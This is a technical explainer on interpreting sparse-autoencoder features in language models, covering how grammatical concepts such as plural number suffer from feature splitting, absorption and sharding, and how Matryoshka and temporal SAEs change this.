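Even a property of the highlighted word can be hard to identify, because each word has many properties. In Zhang and Wang's example, "Socrates is human", the word "Socrates" is a particular name, a named entity, the subject of the sentence, a capitalised word and the first word. A feature that is active there could represent any of these. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the plausible alternatives, such as bridges or San Francisco, are at least close in meaning.

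A grammatical label is a broader claim than a word label, so it needs more evidence, and more examples help only if they vary the right things. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a grammatical feature should keep tracking the same grammatical contrast when the words change, while a word feature may stop responding when its word is replaced. To test the label "the word keys", researchers need sentences with and without "keys". To test "plural subjects", they need singular and plural nouns, as subjects and as objects, with and without a final -s. That makes eight kinds of sentence, each with a range of nouns, and the label could fail on any of them.

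### Why one concept becomes several features

An SAE may also represent a general concept such as "plural" with several narrower features instead of a single one, which is called feature splitting.

The sparsity penalty can encourage this. Suppose the activation for "workers" is p + q, where p represents plural, q represents people, and the two are perpendicular with length 1. With one feature for plurals and another for people, the SAE needs two activations of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A single feature for plural nouns that refer to people, pointing along (p + q)/√2, could reconstruct "workers" just as well with one activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but the combined feature uses one of its k allowed activations instead of two.

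The combined feature takes up an extra entry in the SAE's list, because "wires" still needs a plural feature without the part for people. A large SAE has room for more of these entries. Solinsky and Pakhomov found plural features in Pythia-70M that divide nouns by meaning, as we would expect from this use of entries, though the model itself may also represent the distinction.

Individual features can still be easy to interpret after splitting. "Plural nouns for people" is as clear a label as "plural nouns". Topic features split as well, for example when a feature for dogs gives way to features for breeds. Splitting mainly misleads researchers who look for a single "plural" feature.

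### Absorption and the first-letter experiment

Feature absorption is a worse problem because it leaves gaps in a feature's activity that no one could predict from a sensible label. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested SAE features on the first letter of words, where the right answer is always known. A feature that seemed to represent "starts with S" was active on most such words but inactive on some, such as "short". In that case, the feature for the word "short" also carried the information about its first letter.

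The arithmetic is the same as for splitting, except that the narrow feature already exists. Suppose an SAE has a feature for the word "children". That word is always plural, so the feature's direction can include the plural without adding to the sparsity penalty, and the general plural feature can stay at zero. The general feature is then active on plural nouns except "children" and perhaps "people" and "years". Someone who reads its top examples would call it "plural nouns" and miss the exceptions.

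Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that an inactive feature doesn't mean the information is absent, whether the cause is splitting or absorption. The same problem affects ablation. If the general plural feature is already inactive on "children", setting it to zero changes nothing, although the model may still use the plural there as usual.

Grammatical concepts seem particularly exposed to absorption because nearly every noun or verb form has a fixed value for them. "Children" is always plural and "walked" is nearly always past, so any feature for a single form can absorb the plural or the past tense. Far fewer words belong to only one topic. This argument is based on how SAEs work, though, and the first-letter experiment tested spelling rather than grammar. It would be easy to measure absorption for number or tense with a treebank, by checking whether features for single words are active where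 the general feature should be active but isn't.

### Articles, possessives and quantities

Zhang and Wang give a grammatical example of a related problem they call feature sharding. In a TopK SAE for Pythia-160M, feature 41902 is active on "the", while feature 46571 is active on possessives such as "whose" and the ending 's. In their test texts, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. Yet the two features have similar directions, with a cosine of 0.74, where 1 would mean identical.

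The researchers added each direction to the model's activations in 18 prompts where neither feature was active. Both directions usually raised the score of the same next token, "aim", by 0.56 and 0.61 on average. In English grammar, "the" and "whose" are both determiners, because both come before a noun and only one of them can fill that position. The two features may therefore be parts of one concept that the SAE has split by context. Labels based on the tokens the features promote could reveal this connection, which labels based on the tokens where they are active would miss.

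Zhang and Wang found that in 21.5% of feature pairs with similar directions, the two features were active at largely separate positions. In another 15.3%, one feature was active mostly where the other was too.

Some features also have a clear meaning only in combination with others that are active at the same time. In work from a 2024 research programme, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found such a group for the token "of" in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One feature is active in all the phrases they examined, including "one of", "some of" and "all of". Others distinguish between quantities. The phrase tends to express a smaller quantity, such as "many of", when the feature for "some of" is stronger than the one for "all of", and a larger quantity, such as "almost all of", when it is weaker.

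The highlighted token is always "of", so it doesn't show the quantity. Clarke and colleagues say that the features can still be interpreted largely one by one, but the difference between "many of" and "almost all of" depends on a ratio and has no feature of its own. Groups of features like these became smaller and rarer in larger SAEs. That could mean that the features are cleaner, or that the SAE has replaced combinations of general features with a longer list of specific ones.

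### The cost of a frequent concept

The sparsity penalty is a common but only partly correct explanation for missing grammatical features. Grammatical concepts apply to far more tokens than most topics do, so their features incur the penalty more often, but they also reduce the error more often. Suppose again that a concept has strength 2 and that λ = 1. Without a feature, the squared error is 4. With a feature at its best activation, 1.5, the error is 0.25 and the penalty is 1.5, for a total loss of 1.75. The feature lowers the loss by 2.25 every time the concept occurs. A feature for a concept on 6% of tokens therefore lowers the SAE's total loss more than a feature for one that occurs once in a million tokens, so the rarer concept is more likely to have no feature.

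Frequency becomes a disadvantage when the SAE can represent a property with a smaller sparsity penalty than a dedicated feature would add. Absorption is one way to do this. Another is to use the SAE's constant vector b, which adds no penalty. If a property holds for a share s of all tokens, a feature for it adds a penalty proportional to s. The SAE could instead include the property in b and use a feature for its absence, which adds a penalty proportional to 1 − s. For a property that holds for 80% of tokens, the second solution adds a quarter of the penalty, but leaves the common value without a feature.

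An SAE might therefore have a feature for questions but none for statements, and a search for "statement" features would fail even if the model distinguishes statements from questions perfectly. The default singular in Pythia-70M may partly have the same cause.

Zhang and Wang give a geometric reason why features for near-universal properties are rare. A transformer's activations cluster around one average direction. If the weights that switch a feature on pointed near that direction, the feature would be active on almost every token, which the sparsity requirement discourages. They found that these weights are almost perpendicular to the average direction.

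Some features are still active on many inputs. In the typical SAE studied, which had thousands of features, the ten most frequently active ones accounted for 7.8% of the activation on each input. In the most extreme case, 10% of an SAE's features were active more than 90% of the time. Stronger sparsity often concentrated activity more in a few features, particularly in SAEs with an L1 penalty, but not in every type tested.

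Very frequent features are also hard to test. Testing a label requires examples where the feature is inactive, and a feature that is active nearly everywhere has hardly any.

On average, the judge ranked the excerpts correctly for 61.8% of questions about dominant features and 64.1% of questions about the others. This small gap remained when Zhang and Wang compared features that were active equally often, so frequency does not fully explain it. The gap also does not show that grammar lowers the scores, because many dominant features represent XML and other formats, and the best-scoring ones are often grammatical.

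### Endings that express several concepts at once

Grammatical concepts often change together, while a topic can usually change without forcing a change in other topics. The German definite article has only six forms for 16 combinations of case with gender or plural number. "Der" marks the masculine nominative, the feminine dative, the feminine genitive and the plural genitive. A feature that is active on "der" is easy to label as a word, but it matches neither "masculine" nor "genitive" well.

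Word endings that mark several grammatical concepts at once may be one reason why singular number and masculine gender share so many influential features in the lists of Brinkmann and colleagues. In languages with such endings, a researcher can't always change one concept without changing others, which makes clean minimal pairs hard to write. English has few of these endings, so a method that works for the English plural may give less clear results for Russian or Arabic.

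### Categories that linguists don't use

A feature can have a consistent meaning that doesn't match any standard grammatical term. Hanna and Mueller's object feature in Pythia-70M also responds to nouns after prepositions, so it scores badly when tested against the label "object". A longer label, such as "noun in a position where English would use 'him'", may fit it better. The model also handles prepositional phrases and relative clauses with largely the same features, though grammar treats them as separate categories.

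An SAE is trained without information about which categories a researcher has in mind, so Zhang and McCoy regard the lower scores of their ordinary TopK SAEs as expected.

A failed search is also hard to interpret. Lamsiyah and colleagues list four possible reasons why a researcher might find no feature for a grammatical distinction: the search may have used the wrong layer or component, the SAE's design may rule out the right kind of structure, the training text may contain too few examples, or the encoder may assign poor activations even though a suitable direction exists. It would be reasonable to suspect that the model lacks the category only after ruling these out. The same causes apply to a failed search for a word or topic, but there is rarely any doubt that the word or topic is a natural category.

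### Whether the same features recur

If a feature appears in only one of several SAEs trained on the same model, its label describes that SAE as much as the model. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with different random starting values, or seeds, share only some of their features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) write in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that later work by Gerasimov and colleagues suggests the features that differ between seeds aren't just noise. Individual directions change from seed to seed, but groups of them span subspaces that recur.

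For example, one SAE might have separate features for plurals and for people, while another might have one feature for plurals and one for plural nouns that refer to people. Both pairs of feature directions span the same plane, and both reconstruct "workers" and "wires" exactly. Grammatical number can be recovered from either SAE, but their lists of feature labels differ.

Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data by training SAEs on activations from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens. They matched the features of these SAEs one to one with those of an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They counted a feature as shared if separate comparisons of the encoder weights and the directions gave it the same partner, both with a cosine similarity above 0.7. The results for Gemma-2-2B were as follows.

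| Training tokens | Shared features, L1 SAE | Shared features, BatchTopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

(BatchTopK is a version of TopK that sets the number of active features for a whole batch of tokens rather than for each token.) Even with these smaller amounts of data, reconstruction was often close to that of the SAE trained on 500 million tokens, so good reconstruction does not indicate that the features are reproducible.

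The threshold of 0.7 allows fairly large differences in meaning, since it accepts directions up to about 45 degrees apart, the angle between "plural" and "plural nouns for people" in the example above. The figures may also be higher than they would be with different random seeds. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, including one whose directions hardly agree, the feature has the same index number in both SAEs. This would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random values.

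The most closely matched of these three pairs is grammatical. In both SAEs, the feature responds to comparative adjectives and adverbs, often followed by "than". In the pair with medium agreement, the feature from the SAE trained on 5 million tokens is labeled as being about medicine, while the one from the SAE trained on 500 million is labeled as being about mathematics and code. Three examples are too few to support claims about averages, but they show that a grammatical feature can recur when a topical one does not. Comparatives are part of surface grammar, marked by "-er", "more" and "than" in or near the comparative word. It is unknown whether features for subjects or for the number of a distant noun recur equally well.

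### What Matryoshka and temporal SAEs change

Matryoshka SAEs are meant to reduce splitting and absorption. Their smallest dictionary has too few features to give every word its own, so a plural feature in it has to be active on "children" too. Only the larger dictionaries add narrower features.

Bhalla and colleagues' results fit this account. In their Matryoshka SAEs, the first 20% of features contained nearly all the part-of-speech information that probes could use. But the design does not remove the other difficulties. When Zhang and Wang scored feature labels in Matryoshka SAEs, the labels for the dominant quarter of features still scored lower (61.6%) than those for the other three quarters (64.5–66.5%).

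The temporal SAEs of Bhalla and colleagues build on the Matryoshka design. They reserve 20% of the features for general properties and train these to stay similar from one token to the next. For a token t, the main part of the added loss is

−log [ exp s(zₜ, zₜ₋₁) / Σⱼ exp s(zₜ, zʲₜ₋₁) ]

where z is the list of general feature activations, s is the cosine similarity, and the sum covers the previous token in the same text and the corresponding tokens in the other texts of the batch. The loss is low if the general features at a token resemble those at the previous token more than those in other texts.

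With two texts and invented similarities of 0.9 within each text and 0.1 between them, the loss is 0.37. If the similarity between texts is also 0.9, the loss rises to 0.69. A topic feature lowers the loss because it is steady within a text and absent from most others. A feature for a plural subject may be just as steady within a phrase, but plural subjects are common in all texts, so the feature does little to distinguish one text from another.

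Temporal SAEs made information about topics easier to read, with little or no loss for part of speech. Bhalla and colleagues also tried smoothing over a longer range, by comparing each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour. This raised probe accuracy on Pythia-160M by 11 points for identifying which question a token came from, but lowered it by 10 points for part of speech and hardly changed it for the question's subject area.

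Temporal SAEs are also built on the assumption that grammar is local. This is true of word endings and parts of speech, but agreement requires a model to retain a noun's number over many words. That information changes too slowly for the token-specific features and is too common across texts for the general features. Nobody has yet tested whether temporal SAEs represent it better or worse than ordinary SAEs.

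More training data does not reliably reduce absorption. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on less data often scored better on a standard measure of absorption than the one trained on 500 million tokens. Selecting more varied activations for training improved label scores in 79% of their comparisons but made reconstruction worse, and they don't report which kinds of feature benefited.

Lamsiyah and colleagues describe other designs that link narrow features to a broader parent or treat a whole subspace as the unit of interpretation. The second approach seems well suited to grammatical number, since subspaces recur across seeds more reliably than single directions. For Pythia-70M, it would mean testing the eight plural features as a group on every plural noun in a treebank, instead of trying to identify one of them as the plural feature.
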